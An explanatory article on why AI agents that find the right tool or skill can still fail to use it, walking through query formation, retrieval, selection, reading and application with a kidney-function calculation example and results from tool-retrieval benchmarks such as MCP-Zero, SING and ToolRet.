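# Why finding the right document does not ensure correct tool use by AI agents

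## The five stages from a request to a correct tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing actions, carrying them out with other software and taking the results into account. The model alone only produces text. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say interest in tools arose because a model by itself has no knowledge beyond its training data and struggles with exact computation and with operating external systems. Early systems gave a model one or a few tools, such as a web browser or a calculator. By 2023 researchers were training models on thousands of real programming interfaces. An agent with that many tools has to find the right one before using it, and can still get the task wrong after finding it.

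### Tools, skills and libraries

A tool is a function or service that a model can call, such as a currency converter or a database query. The model writes out the tool's name and the values to pass to it, called arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to language models from servers. An MCP tool definition contains a name, usually a text description, and a schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types. A program sends one kind of request to list a server's tools and another to call one. A schema can require that an argument called "creatinine" be a number, but it does not give the unit unless its author adds a note.

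A skill is a packaged set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load to handle one kind of task. In the format that the AI company Anthropic published and described in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a skill is a folder whose main file opens with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. According to Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, a tool exposes an operation, while a skill records when and how to carry one out. They add that MCP makes tools easier to reach but does not specify how to combine them into a reliable procedure.

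A tool library is the whole collection of tools or skills that an agent can search. Agents search because the library does not all fit in the model's context, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions for a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins, and that Claude models get worse at picking the right tool once more than 30 to 50 are available. Libraries can be far larger than that. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that one online marketplace, SkillsMP, had over a million skills in April 2026.

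The usual remedy is to show the model a little information at first and more when it needs it. Under the open Agent Skills standard, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill. In a very large library, even the names take up too much room, so a search system returns only a few matches. Anthropic's searches up to 10,000 tools and returns up to five by default. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, loading tool definitions only when needed adds a discovery step and makes the agent depend on finding the relevant tool.

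### What goes into each stage and what comes out

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Query formation | The task, or one part of it | A search request |
| Retrieval | The search request and the tool library | A ranked list of candidates |
| Selection | The candidates, often only as names and short descriptions | One chosen candidate, or a decision to use none |
| Reading | The full text of the chosen candidate | What the tool does, requires and returns |
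| Application | That information and the facts of the case | A tool call or a completed procedure, and an answer that uses the result |

Loading brings a candidate's full text into the model's context, normally between selection and reading. Anthropic's tool search, however, automatically loads the full definition of every match before the model selects a tool.

Su and colleagues divide the process into retrieval, incorporation and application, while *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) divides it into discovery, selection and use. The five-stage division separates writing the query from running the search, and reading the instructions from following them, because in each pair either step can fail while the other succeeds.

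### A kidney-function calculation

Suppose that a clinician asks an agent for a patient's creatinine clearance in order to set the dose of a drug. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and its clearance, in millilitres per minute, indicates how well they do so. The patient is a man of 60 who weighs 72 kg and is of normal build, so his weight needs no correction. The laboratory reports his creatinine as 106 µmol/L. The drug's label calls for the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

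clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

The formula takes weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL, and for women it multiplies the result by 0.85. The 72 in the denominator is a constant that happens to match this patient's weight. Dividing the creatinine value of 106 µmol/L by 88.42 converts it to 1.2 mg/dL, so the correct result is (140 − 60) × 72 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 67 mL/min.

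The library holds several kidney-function calculators, which is realistic. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a test set for medical calculation, covers 55 calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault. It also covers CKD-EPI and MDRD, which estimate a related quantity called the glomerular filtration rate.

**Query formation.** A useful query would be "Cockcroft-Gault creatinine clearance for drug dosing". An agent that shortens the request to "estimate kidney function" drops the words that distinguish the right calculator from similar ones. The search system can then return CKD-EPI and MDRD even if it works correctly.

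**Retrieval.** The search can fail even when the query is good. If the library lists the calculator as "CrCl (C-G)" with no description, a search system that matches words finds none in common with the query and ranks the other calculators above it. The agent then never receives the right tool as a candidate.

**Selection.** All three calculators are on the list, and the agent picks CKD-EPI. The 2021 version gives about 69 for this man (in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface), which is too close to 67 to reveal the mistake. An automatic grader could miss it too. *MedCalc-Bench* accepts any answer within 5 percent of the reference, as Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Scores to Steps*, and 69 falls inside that margin. Their list of typical errors includes the reverse case, using Cockcroft-Gault when the patient's condition called for CKD-EPI. When they graded the formula, the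 extracted values and the arithmetic separately, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent. They also tightened the numerical tolerance, so only part of that drop can come from right answers reached by a wrong method.

**Reading.** The agent opens the right document, the documentation for the Cockcroft-Gault calculator, which gives a sex coefficient of 1 for men and 0.85 for women. The agent misreads 0.85 as a fixed part of the formula and enters it for this patient, who is a man. The result, about 57 mL/min, is too low.

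Such details can change the result. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote a Cockcroft-Gault program for the same patient under two conditions. Given the formula text and the list of patient values, the model entered an ideal body weight of 52.8 kg. Without them, it entered the actual weight, 61.0 kg, and got 46.81 mL/min, while the reference answer was 40.97. Both programs implemented Cockcroft-Gault, so the model knew the equation but applied the wrong rule for the weight when it lacked the text. Because the second condition withheld the text, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model misreads text it has.

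**Application.** This time the agent reads everything correctly, including the unit, but copies 106 from the laboratory report into the creatinine field without converting it. The calculator correctly computes (140 − 60) × 72 ÷ (72 × 106), or about 0.75 mL/min, which would indicate almost no kidney function. Wang and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a creatinine of 134 µmol/L enters the formula as 134 mg/dL.

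Application is easier when the patient's record states every input. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a system that correctly computed a Cockcroft-Gault clearance of 25.24 mL/min for an 87-year-old man whose note listed his weight and his creatinine, already in mg/dL. Its extraction errors clustered in calculators that need clinical interpretation. In one case, it failed to infer high cholesterol from the fact that the patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, which better search would not have fixed. Su and colleagues designed the skills in their benchmark to require this kind of application. Each skill contains a general method and no answers, so an agent with the correct skill must still work out which case applies, take the values from the question and carry out the procedure.

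### Multiplying the stages

A request gets through the chain only if every stage succeeds. The probability of that is a product:

P(success) = P(query) × P(retrieval | query) × P(selection | query, retrieval) × P(reading | query, retrieval, selection) × P(application | all earlier stages)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is a conditional success rate, which is how often a stage succeeds among cases where the earlier stages succeeded. Wang and colleagues define the "conditional correctness" of a step in a medical calculation the same way.

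In an invented example, the five stages have success rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. Out of 1,000 requests, 950 lead to a good query and 855 to a list that contains the right tool. The agent selects that tool in 684 cases, understands its documentation in about 616 and calls it correctly in about 523. The overall success rate is about 0.52, although every stage has a rate of at least 0.80. Of the 855 requests for which the search found the right tool, about 332 (39 percent) still fail.

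Perfect retrieval would recover the 95 requests lost at that stage, but only about 58 of them would pass selection, reading and application, so overall success would rise to about 0.58. Perfect selection would raise it to 0.65. In general, perfecting one stage divides overall success by that stage's old rate, so fixing the weakest stage helps most.

This arithmetic assumes that the later rates stay the same for the rescued requests, which may not be true. A tool with a poor description is hard to find and probably also hard to use. If so, better retrieval helps less than the formula predicts. Experimenters can measure the gain directly by replacing one stage's output with the correct answer, a method called oracle substitution.

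Only conditional rates can go into the product, and published rates are often not conditional. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* measures discovery, selection and usage each as a share of all the correct tools or calls for a task. For the invented agent, those figures would be about 0.86, 0.68 and 0.52. Each already includes the losses from earlier stages, so multiplying them would count early failures more than once. The paper adapted its usage measure from the benchmark TRAJECT-Bench, which counted usage only where the agent had selected a correct tool. By that measure, the same agent would score about 0.77.

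### Where the formula stops holding

The product covers only one route to the answer, and an agent may have others. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) accounts for this in a puzzle where an agent must open a set of locked doors, either by assembling a machine that yields the keys or by slowly collecting the keys one at a time. It expresses overall success as the product of three rates along the machine route, plus a term for success without the machine. This sum is exact, but the product alone is exact only when the added term is zero.

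In the kidney example, the extra term covers cases where the agent never finds the calculator and works out Cockcroft-Gault from memory. This term can be large. When Su and colleagues tested six open-weight models, all weaker than today's best, on medical calculations without giving them any skill, the models answered 22 to 58 percent correctly. Agents can also succeed within the chain after an earlier stage fails. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), which separates agents that never investigated a tool from agents that had the evidence and failed to apply it, notes that an agent can act correctly without having received the evidence. For example, an agent might convert 106 to 1.2 without using the documentation, because creatinine in mg/dL is usually close to 1. A high success rate at application therefore does not show that reading worked.

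Agents can also return to an earlier stage. Many run in a loop in which the model reasons, acts, observes the result and decides what to do next. Hu and colleagues trace this loop to a method called ReAct. An agent that finds only CKD-EPI and MDRD on its list can search again with a better query. If it always noticed a failed retrieval, and a second attempt had the same independent 0.90 chance of success, the success rate for that stage would rise to 0.99.

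The difficulty for the agent is noticing that a call has gone wrong. MCP distinguishes malformed requests from errors in executing the tool, and it includes out-of-range values among the execution errors that a model can use to correct itself and retry. A calculator that rejected a creatinine of 106 mg/dL would let the agent convert the unit and call again. Even without such a check, a clearance of 0.75 ought to look wrong for a patient with no sign of kidney failure. But no range check would catch the 57 from the misread coefficient or the 69 from the wrong calculator, because both are plausible values for a man of 60.

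Finally, the formula depends on a definition of the right tool. Benchmarks mark a gold tool for each task, and that label can be too narrow. For example, an agent that ignores the kidney calculators and enters the Cockcroft-Gault formula into a general-purpose code interpreter also gets 67 mL/min, but a benchmark that accepts only the dedicated calculator would record a selection failure even though the answer is correct. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) approached this problem by running several agent systems on the same task and treating a tool as critical only if every successful run called it.

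## Turning a task into a search query

An agent can search a tool library with the user's own words or write its own query. The user's words often make a poor query because people describe the result they want, while tool descriptions state what a program does. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to make an audio recording "high quality". A suitable tool is lfilter, a function from a scientific software library, but its description mentions only filtering data.

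### What a request leaves out

Users usually don't name the method their task requires. *SkillReason* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a user who asks how to keep an industrial robot arm on its path when its load keeps changing. A search on those words may return a general skill for path tracking, but the user needs one that models the changing load and adapts the controller to it.

Jiang and colleagues built a test set of 3,729 such requests, averaging about 33 words, over a library of 61,228 skills. SkillRouter and SkillRet, two search models that other researchers had trained specifically to find skills, ranked the right skill first for 28.0 and 27.0 percent of the requests. A general-purpose model of the same size did so for 29.9 percent. Both specialised models beat it on a different benchmark, where requests average 173 words and often spell out the procedure, so their training did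 not carry over to short requests. Further training on matched requests and skills raised the general-purpose model's figure to 35.2 percent, and adding written reasoning about what each request needs raised it to 45.2 percent, so a search model can learn to infer some of what users leave unsaid.

Many tasks also have several parts. For example, analysing how rain affects retail sales requires a weather service and a source of business data. Many search systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for tools whose embeddings are close to the query's. If the whole task is sent as one query, its embedding has to be close to the embeddings of two unrelated tools.

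Other needs become clear only after a first result. In an example from Fang and Glass, a user wants to modify a password. The ModifyPassword tool requires a token from another tool, GetUserToken. A search for "modify password" ranks ModifyPassword first, followed by tools such as ForgotPassword and ModifyAgenda, but GetUserToken is not in the top five. An agent that reads the arguments of ModifyPassword can learn that it needs a token and search for one.

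### Searching once or at every step

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai et al., 2025) measures how much the wording of a request matters. It covers 1,228 working tools from ten domains, such as travel and finance, and pairs each set of independent tool calls with a direct request and an indirect one. One direct request asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports, and a list of cities for comparing living costs. The indirect version replaces the company names with "a major U.S. hotel aggregator" and "the leading global booking portal".

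In tests by He and colleagues, Claude-4, a 2025 model, first worked without search, with all the tools from the right domain in its context. It chose exactly the gold tools for 84.6 percent of the direct requests and 44.5 percent of the indirect ones. The researchers then added a search on the user's words that returned 20 tools. For direct requests, the search found 84 to 95 percent of the gold tools, depending on the search model and on whether it covered one domain or all ten. For indirect requests, it found 46 to 59 percent, and Claude-4's exact matches fell to between 1 and 3 percent.

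Exact matches fall so far because each task needs at least three tools, and some need ten or more. If a search had an independent 58 percent chance of finding each gold tool, it would find every tool for a three-tool task about 20 percent of the time and every tool for a five-tool task about 7 percent of the time. Some of the drop between the two wordings may also come from the labels. Several companies besides Priceline fit the description "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", and an agent that chose another company's tool would be marked wrong.

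He and colleagues next ran Claude-4 in a ReAct loop of reasoning and acting. They compared one search at the start (static retrieval) with a new search before each step (dynamic retrieval).

| Tools available to Claude-4 | Exact matches, direct wording | Exact matches, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| All tools from the right domain, no search | 89.2% | 46.3% |
| One search at the start | 88.6% | 3.1% |
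| A new search at each step | 93.3% | 47.2% |

Repeated search helped a little with direct requests and a great deal with indirect ones, probably because the agent split each request into parts and put each part in plainer words. It cannot have helped by revealing new needs along the way, since the tool calls in these tasks do not depend on one another. Each search also returned another 20 tools, so the agent probably saw more candidates in total, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The benchmark also has tasks in which each call uses the output of the previous one. These come in a single wording, and step-by-step search raised exact matches on them only from 81.7 to 84.9 percent.

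Even with repeated search, Claude-4 matched the gold tools for fewer than half of the indirect requests, about the same as when it was given the whole domain. Better search cannot help when the model has misunderstood the request. In one case, a family wanted to stay somewhere "that past guests have loved". The model chose a Priceline tool that looks up locations, but the gold answer was a Hotels.com search sorted by review score.

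Fang and Glass trained a small model, ToolQP, to split a task into sub-tasks and write a query for each, looking at the results before writing the next query. They compared it with a single search on the user's words on two sets of complex tasks, one with 13,000 tools to search and the other with 1,600. With ToolQP, the success rate of an agent running on Qwen3-30B rose from 51.9 to 60.2 percent on the first set and from 40.3 to 48.3 percent on the second.

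Rewriting can also lower success. Re-Invoke, an earlier method that extracts the user's intentions and expands the tool descriptions, raised success on the first set to 57.9 percent but lowered it on the second to 28.6 percent. ToolQP also searches with the user's original words in case its plan is bad. When Fang and Glass removed the original words, the share of tasks with every gold tool in the top ten fell from 35.8 to 33.3 percent on benchmarks unlike the training data. They attribute the drop to incomplete or wrong plans.

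### MCP-Zero: a structured request for a missing tool

*MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) has the model that is carrying out the task write the search query. The model starts without a list of tools and is instructed to request a tool whenever it cannot proceed with its own knowledge. Each request has a server field, for the platform or area of access, and a tool field, for the operation and what it acts on. When asked to debug a file of code, the model first requests a tool that reads files, then one that edits code, and finally one that runs commands.

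The search has two stages. The system first compares the server field with the description of each server. Because those descriptions are often a single sentence, it also compares the field with a longer summary written by a language model, and keeps the higher of the two similarities. It then compares the tool field with the description of every tool on the best-matching servers and ranks the tools by this score:

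score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

Here s_server and s_tool are the two similarities. The last factor favours a tool with one very strong match. For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.32, while two similarities of 0.65 give 0.27. Without that factor, the second tool would rank higher, with 0.42 against 0.40.

In MCP-Zero, the model can reword its request and search again if no returned tool fits. *ETOM* (2025), which reimplements MCP-Zero, notes that the original paper and code give no concrete details of this step.

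Fei and colleagues tested the requests on API-Bank, a set of conversations from which they took 48 tools. Searching with the user's words ranked the right tool first in 65 to 72 percent of cases, compared with 90 to 97 percent for requests written by the models. This is good evidence that a model's wording matches tool descriptions better than a user's does. The test provides little evidence about large libraries, though. It used only 48 tools, and it skipped the first stage of the search because API-Bank does not group tools by server.

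### SING: linking tools to what people use them for

Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, tried MCP-Zero on a much larger library, with 7,471 tools on 779 servers. They argue that a well-worded request can still fail when the tool description it has to match is incomplete or ambiguous. Their system, SING, therefore adds information to the library before any search.

A language model first writes realistic user requests for each tool and extends some into tasks that need several tools in a row. It then extracts "intentions" from these requests, which are short phrases that each pair an action with an object. One GitHub tool's description says only that it searches for repositories, but its intentions include "rank repositories by fork count" and "filter projects by creation date". The model must also include steps that the user doesn't mention but would need before or after using the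 tool. That could help with hidden requirements such as the password token.

The system then merges similar intentions and builds a graph with 31,756 nodes and 57,524 links. The graph links each server to its tools and each tool to its intentions. Tools on different servers can share an intention, so the graph connects tools whose descriptions have little in common. It also links tools that appear in the same multi-step task, with more weight for pairs that occur more often.

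The agent begins a task with no tools. At each step it can search, call a tool it has already found, or give its answer. For a search, it writes a version of the whole request and a set of sub-tasks. SING matches these to intentions and tools in the graph and runs Personalized PageRank from the matches. This method models a random walk that keeps returning to its starting points, so nodes with many short connections to them score highest. SING ranks servers by adding this graph score to the best similarity between the server and any part of the request. It then ranks the tools on the top servers separately for each sub-task x:

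score(t) = λ₁ · sim(x, description of t) + λ₂ · max sim(x, z) + λ₃ · g(t)

In this formula, t is the tool, sim is the similarity between two texts, z stands for each of the tool's intentions, and g(t) is the tool's graph score. Shi and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Suppose the sub-task is to find the most copied projects on GitHub. With invented numbers, the repository search tool might score 0.45 for its description, 0.80 for the intention about fork counts and 0.30 for its graph score, a total of 1.55. A rival tool with scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10 would total 1.25. The repository tool therefore ranks first, although the rival would rank first on descriptions alone.

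On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 multi-step tasks, searching the full library once with the user's words placed an average of 16 percent of a task's gold servers in the top five results. MCP-Zero reached 20 percent and SING 32 percent. The top five included all the gold servers for 2.0 percent of tasks with the single search, 2.6 percent with MCP-Zero and 5.4 percent with SING. (Shi and colleagues define the first three percentages as the share of tasks where at least one gold server was found, but the high ranks they report for the first gold server would then be impossible. The percentages fit the average share of gold servers found.)

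### A question about the moon

SING can match only the needs that the agent puts into its queries. To answer one MCP-Atlas question about the novel *The Haunting of Hill House*, the agent must find the phase of the moon on the day and month its author died, but in the year the book came out. It first has to identify the author, Shirley Jackson, and find the date of her death and the year of publication.

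The agent searched for variants of "moon phase historical date" and made one generic search for Wikipedia knowledge. It never searched for the author's death date or for a biography tool, so Shi and colleagues class this as a failure of query formation. This classification is somewhat doubtful because a Wikipedia tool could have supplied the date if the agent had used it to look that up.

In another task, a good query failed. The agent needed to count Twitter posts in a cloud database, so it searched for a tool to query that kind of database. The data was in Cassandra, but the search kept returning tools for MongoDB, a different database system, even after the agent reworded the query more than fifteen times. Repeated searching does not help when the search system ranks the necessary tool too low every time.

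The search itself may cause more errors than the query does. In its error analysis, *LiveMCPBench* (2025) attributed 50.0 percent of errors to the search and 13.3 percent to queries that did not match what the task required.

### How much better search helped

Shi and colleagues ran complete tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model. In one condition, they gave the agent the gold servers, so it did not need to search. In the others, it searched either the full library or a smaller one containing only the benchmark's servers.

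| How the agent got its tools | MCP-Atlas tasks passed | MCP-Universe tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold servers supplied | 65.2% | 40.3% |
| MCP-Zero, smaller library | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| SING, smaller library | 49.6% | 47.1% |
| MCP-Zero, full library | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| SING, full library | 40.2% | 45.1% |

SING beat MCP-Zero in every comparison. On MCP-Atlas, however, more than a third of the tasks failed even with the correct servers supplied.

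For each failed MCP-Atlas task, a language model, which can misjudge, identified the earliest cause. In the full library, retrieval failures fell from 156 with MCP-Zero to 91 with SING. Failures with other causes rose from 173 to 208, so the total fell only from 329 to 299. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise in other failures to more tasks getting past the search and then failing later, for example because the agent entered a wrong argument or misread a result.

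Multiplying the success rates of the stages predicts a loss of about this size. With MCP-Zero, 344 of the 500 tasks avoided a retrieval failure, and about half of those (171) passed. If the 65 tasks rescued from retrieval failure had passed at the same rate, about 32 fewer tasks would have failed, close to the actual 30.

With the smaller library, however, retrieval failures fell by 20, from 84 to 64, and failed tasks fell by 21, from 273 to 252. The same calculation predicts only about 11 fewer failed tasks. The difference of ten tasks could be chance, but the result shows that a gain in retrieval does not have to shrink at later stages.

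### When agents succeed without the gold servers

With the full library, agents passed 40.2 percent of MCP-Atlas tasks (201), although all the gold servers appeared in the top five for only 5.4 percent (27). Agents therefore passed at least 174 tasks without having all the gold servers in the top five. In some of these tasks, they may have found the missing servers in later searches. In others, they could have passed with an incomplete answer, because MCP-Atlas requires an answer to cover only 75 percent of the expected facts.

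An agent can also get a complete answer from tools outside the gold servers. One task asks for the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska. Its gold servers provide information on national parks and run code, but the agent used neither. SING returned several map services. The first one the agent tried was unavailable, so it got the coordinates of both parks from OpenStreetMap and worked out the distance itself. Its answer of about 1,279 km was close enough to the reference value of 1,283.5 km to pass.

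The gold label was too narrow here, as in the kidney example. Gold labels are still informative, since supplying the gold servers raised the pass rate from 40.2 to 65.2 percent. The number of alternatives a benchmark misses depends on how it was built. When Jiang and colleagues also counted as correct any skill that a language model judged to be a valid substitute, the share of requests with a correct skill ranked first rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They had already removed requests whose intended skill was hard to tell apart from similar ones, which probably kept the increase small.

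On MCP-Universe, the agent passed 47.1 percent of tasks when it used SING with the smaller library and 45.1 percent with the full one, compared with 40.3 percent when it was given the gold servers. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because SING gave the agent a short list of tools for each sub-task, whereas a gold server comes with all its tools, including many the task does not need. A test in *MCP-Universe* (2025) makes this plausible, because connecting unrelated servers, for a total of 94 tools, cut Claude-4.0-Sonnet's success rate on location and navigation tasks from 22.2 to 11.1 percent. Another possible explanation is that SING could reach useful tools on servers outside the gold set. Shi and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

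The advantage is 10 to 14 tasks out of 206, and results from live services vary from run to run, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a gold set can be sufficient for a task without being the best set for the agent. The pass rate with gold servers is therefore a useful comparison, but better search could exceed it.

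## Retrieving candidate tools, and what the scores measure

After an agent writes a query, a search system ranks the tools in the library and returns the top few. Most systems compare words, embeddings or both, and many then use a slower model to reorder the best matches.

### How a search system ranks tools

The standard keyword method is BM25. It scores each tool by the words that its text shares with the query:

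score = Σ idf(w) × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. For each word, f is the number of times it appears in the tool's text, L is the length of that text, and A is the average length across the library. Common values for the constants k and b are 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(w) gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of tools and n is the number that contain the word. If 4 of 1,000 tools mention "creatinine" and 200 mention "estimate", the weights are 5.4 and 1.6, so a match on "creatinine" counts more than three times as much. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. In a text of average length, two mentions count 1.4 times as much as one, and ten count about twice as much as one.

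BM25 does badly when the request and the tool's text use different words. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse customers' emotions over the phone for a Russian telecom company. The right tool is a model that recognises emotion in Russian speech, but its name shares no keywords with the request, so BM25 misses it.

Embedding search can find some of these matches. The embedding model processes the tools in advance and the query when it arrives, and the system ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

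cos(q, t) = (q · t) ÷ (|q| × |t|)

For example, if the query is (0.6, 0.8), a tool at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a tool at (1, 0) scores 0.60. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) uses this method to rank a pool of 1,897 tools.

The embedding model processes each tool's text before the query arrives, so it can lose a detail that matters for a particular request. A reranker avoids this by processing the query and the tool's text together. One kind, a cross-encoder, scores one query-tool pair at a time. A general language model can instead process a whole shortlist and score or order the tools. Both are too slow to run on every tool in a large library, so they rerank only the results of a first search.

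The company Arcade combines all of these steps except the general language model. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes how its system merges BM25 and embedding results, then almost always reorders the top candidates with a cross-encoder. Ranking takes a median of 131 milliseconds. A reranker can move the right tool from twelfth place to first, but it cannot add a tool that the initial search missed.

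### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose that a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking without giving the booking number. The agent needs find_booking to get the number and cancel_booking to use it. The search returns five tools:

1. change_booking
2. cancel_flight
3. cancel_booking
4. booking_policy
5. create_booking

One required tool is third in the list and the other is missing. The table shows the list's scores on common measures, and what they would be if cancel_booking were first.

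| Measure | Definition for one request | This list | cancel_booking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at 5 | 1 if any required tool is in the first five, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall at 5 | Share of the required tools in the first five | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full recall at 5, or completeness | 1 if every required tool is in the first five, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ the rank of the first required tool | 0.33 | 1.00 |
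| nDCG at 5 | Rank-weighted credit ÷ the credit for a perfect list | 0.31 | 0.61 |

In nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), each required tool at rank i earns a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1), and the score is the list's total credit divided by that of a perfect list. If only one of two required tools is retrieved, in third place, the list earns 1 ÷ log₂ 4, or 0.5. A perfect list would have the two tools in first and second place and earn 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.63, or 0.31.

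The agent cannot cancel the booking with either list unless it gets the number some other way. Even so, both lists count as hits, and the second has a perfect reciprocal rank. Recall and nDCG can also be high despite a missing tool when a task needs many. If a task needs ten tools and the search puts nine of them in the first nine places but leaves out the tenth, recall at 10 is 0.90 and nDCG is 0.94, but full recall is zero.

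The gap between these measures is large in practice. Sorathiya and colleagues tested their system on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a task can require many calls. BM25 put at least one required tool in the top 15 for 95.2 percent of requests, but the full system, with BM25 as its first stage, returned an average of only 26.2 percent of the required tools. SING's results on MCP-Atlas follow the same pattern.

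*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) shows how an average over many requests can hide poor results on those that need several tools. On the benchmark ToolRet, the embedding model bge-base placed every needed tool in its top 10 results for 50.7 percent of requests overall, but for 67.2 percent of requests that needed one tool and 12.9 percent of those that needed four or more. The choice of retriever also depends on the number of tools needed. A model trained on tool searches did slightly worse than bge-base on single-tool requests (64.2 percent against 67.2) but better on two-tool requests (52.5 percent against 42.6).

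Zhang then compared several search methods on 345 AppWorld requests, which required a median of six tools each. Within the top 16 results, BM25 never returned every required tool, and bge-base did so for 2.0 percent of requests. COLT, a retriever that learns which tools belong together, reached 32.8 percent after training on 90 labelled requests from the same apps. AnyTool, in which language models browse the library app by app, reached 30.1 percent without training, but took about five minutes and a median of 31 model calls per request.

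COLT and AnyTool failed in different ways. Of the tools COLT missed, 58 percent ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have included them. AnyTool usually found the tool named in the request but stopped before finding the tools that supply its inputs, as in the booking example.

To see whether complete sets matter, Zhang gave an agent COLT's top 16 tools for each of 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks with a complete set and on 2 of the 39 with an incomplete one. With the gold tools supplied, it succeeded on 26 of those 39. Better retrieval could therefore have prevented many of the failures, but 13 tasks failed even with the right tools. The 39 tasks were probably harder to begin with, since the agent never failed on the other 21, so the gap between the two groups' success rates overstates the effect of retrieval.

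### ToolRet: why ordinary retrievers did badly

Researchers had often tested agents with only 10 to 20 preselected tools. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) introduced ToolRet to test the search for tools. ToolRet combines more than 30 existing datasets into 7,615 requests and a library of 43,215 tools. The tools are web services, code functions, or applications described in ordinary prose.

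Models that were good at finding documents struggled to find tools. Averaged over the three categories, the best system put every relevant tool in its top 10 results for 34.1 percent of requests. ColBERT, a neural model trained on ordinary web searches, averaged an nDCG of 19.5 out of 100, lower than BM25's 22.3. Reranking did not always help, and one reranker lowered the best embedding model's nDCG from 33.8 to 28.9.

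Shi, Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, requests share few words with the documentation of the right tools, so a retriever has to infer what kind of tool would help. Second, the retrievers had learned from searches for information, where a good result is a passage about the same subject. Training them on more than 200,000 examples of tool search improved them considerably, which gives the second reason some experimental support.

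Adding an instruction to each request, for example to retrieve tools that turn audio into accurate text, raised the best average full recall from 34.1 to 48.9 percent. GPT-4o generated these instructions based on the target tools. In real use, the target tools are not known in advance, so the higher figure is probably an overestimate.

The study also measured how much poor retrieval lowers an agent's pass rate. On G1, a part of the benchmark ToolBench, GPT-3.5 passed 50.60 percent of tasks when it used tools found by the retriever bge-large. This was 11.40 points lower than with the tools preselected for the benchmark, which implies that 62 percent of tasks passed with those tools and 38 percent failed even though suitable tools were supplied. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures don't describe current agents.

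Newer retrievers do better on ToolRet but still miss many tools. Partee and colleagues, testing their own company's product, report that the top 10 results included every relevant tool for 45.2 percent of requests, compared with 28.8 percent for BM25 under the same conditions.

The same product looks much better in complete office tasks that use services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Its first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93 percent. These searches were easier than those in ToolRet because the library had only 100 tools and the agent wrote its own search requests. The agent completed 276 of the 327 sessions, so at least 28 failed even though the first search had returned every required tool.

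### Why benchmarks disagree about whether retrieval is solved

*When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (Liu, James and colleagues, August 2026) tested one embedding model, BGE-M3, on several sets of requests. It measured coverage, the share of requests with at least one gold tool in the top 20 results.

| Test set | Requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | 765 | 98.4% |
| ToolRet, one style of web request | 1,100 | 80.8% |
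| ToolRet, web requests from 19 sources | 4,996 | 73.7% |
| ToolRet, full set | 7,726 | 56.4% |

Coverage is the same measure as a hit, so it does not show how often the search found everything a task needed. High coverage on StableToolBench alone therefore does not show that retrieval is solved. Getting a tool into the top 20 is also easier than ranking it first. Even after a trained reranker reordered the StableToolBench candidates, a gold tool came first for only 68.5 percent of the requests that had one on the list.

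The size of the library probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. StableToolBench is derived from ToolBench, and the 1,100 ToolRet requests follow ToolBench's style. But the StableToolBench library has only about 172,000 tokens, while ToolRet's has about 7.5 million (about 43,000 tools, with an average of 175 tokens of documentation each). A larger library contains more tools that resemble the right one.

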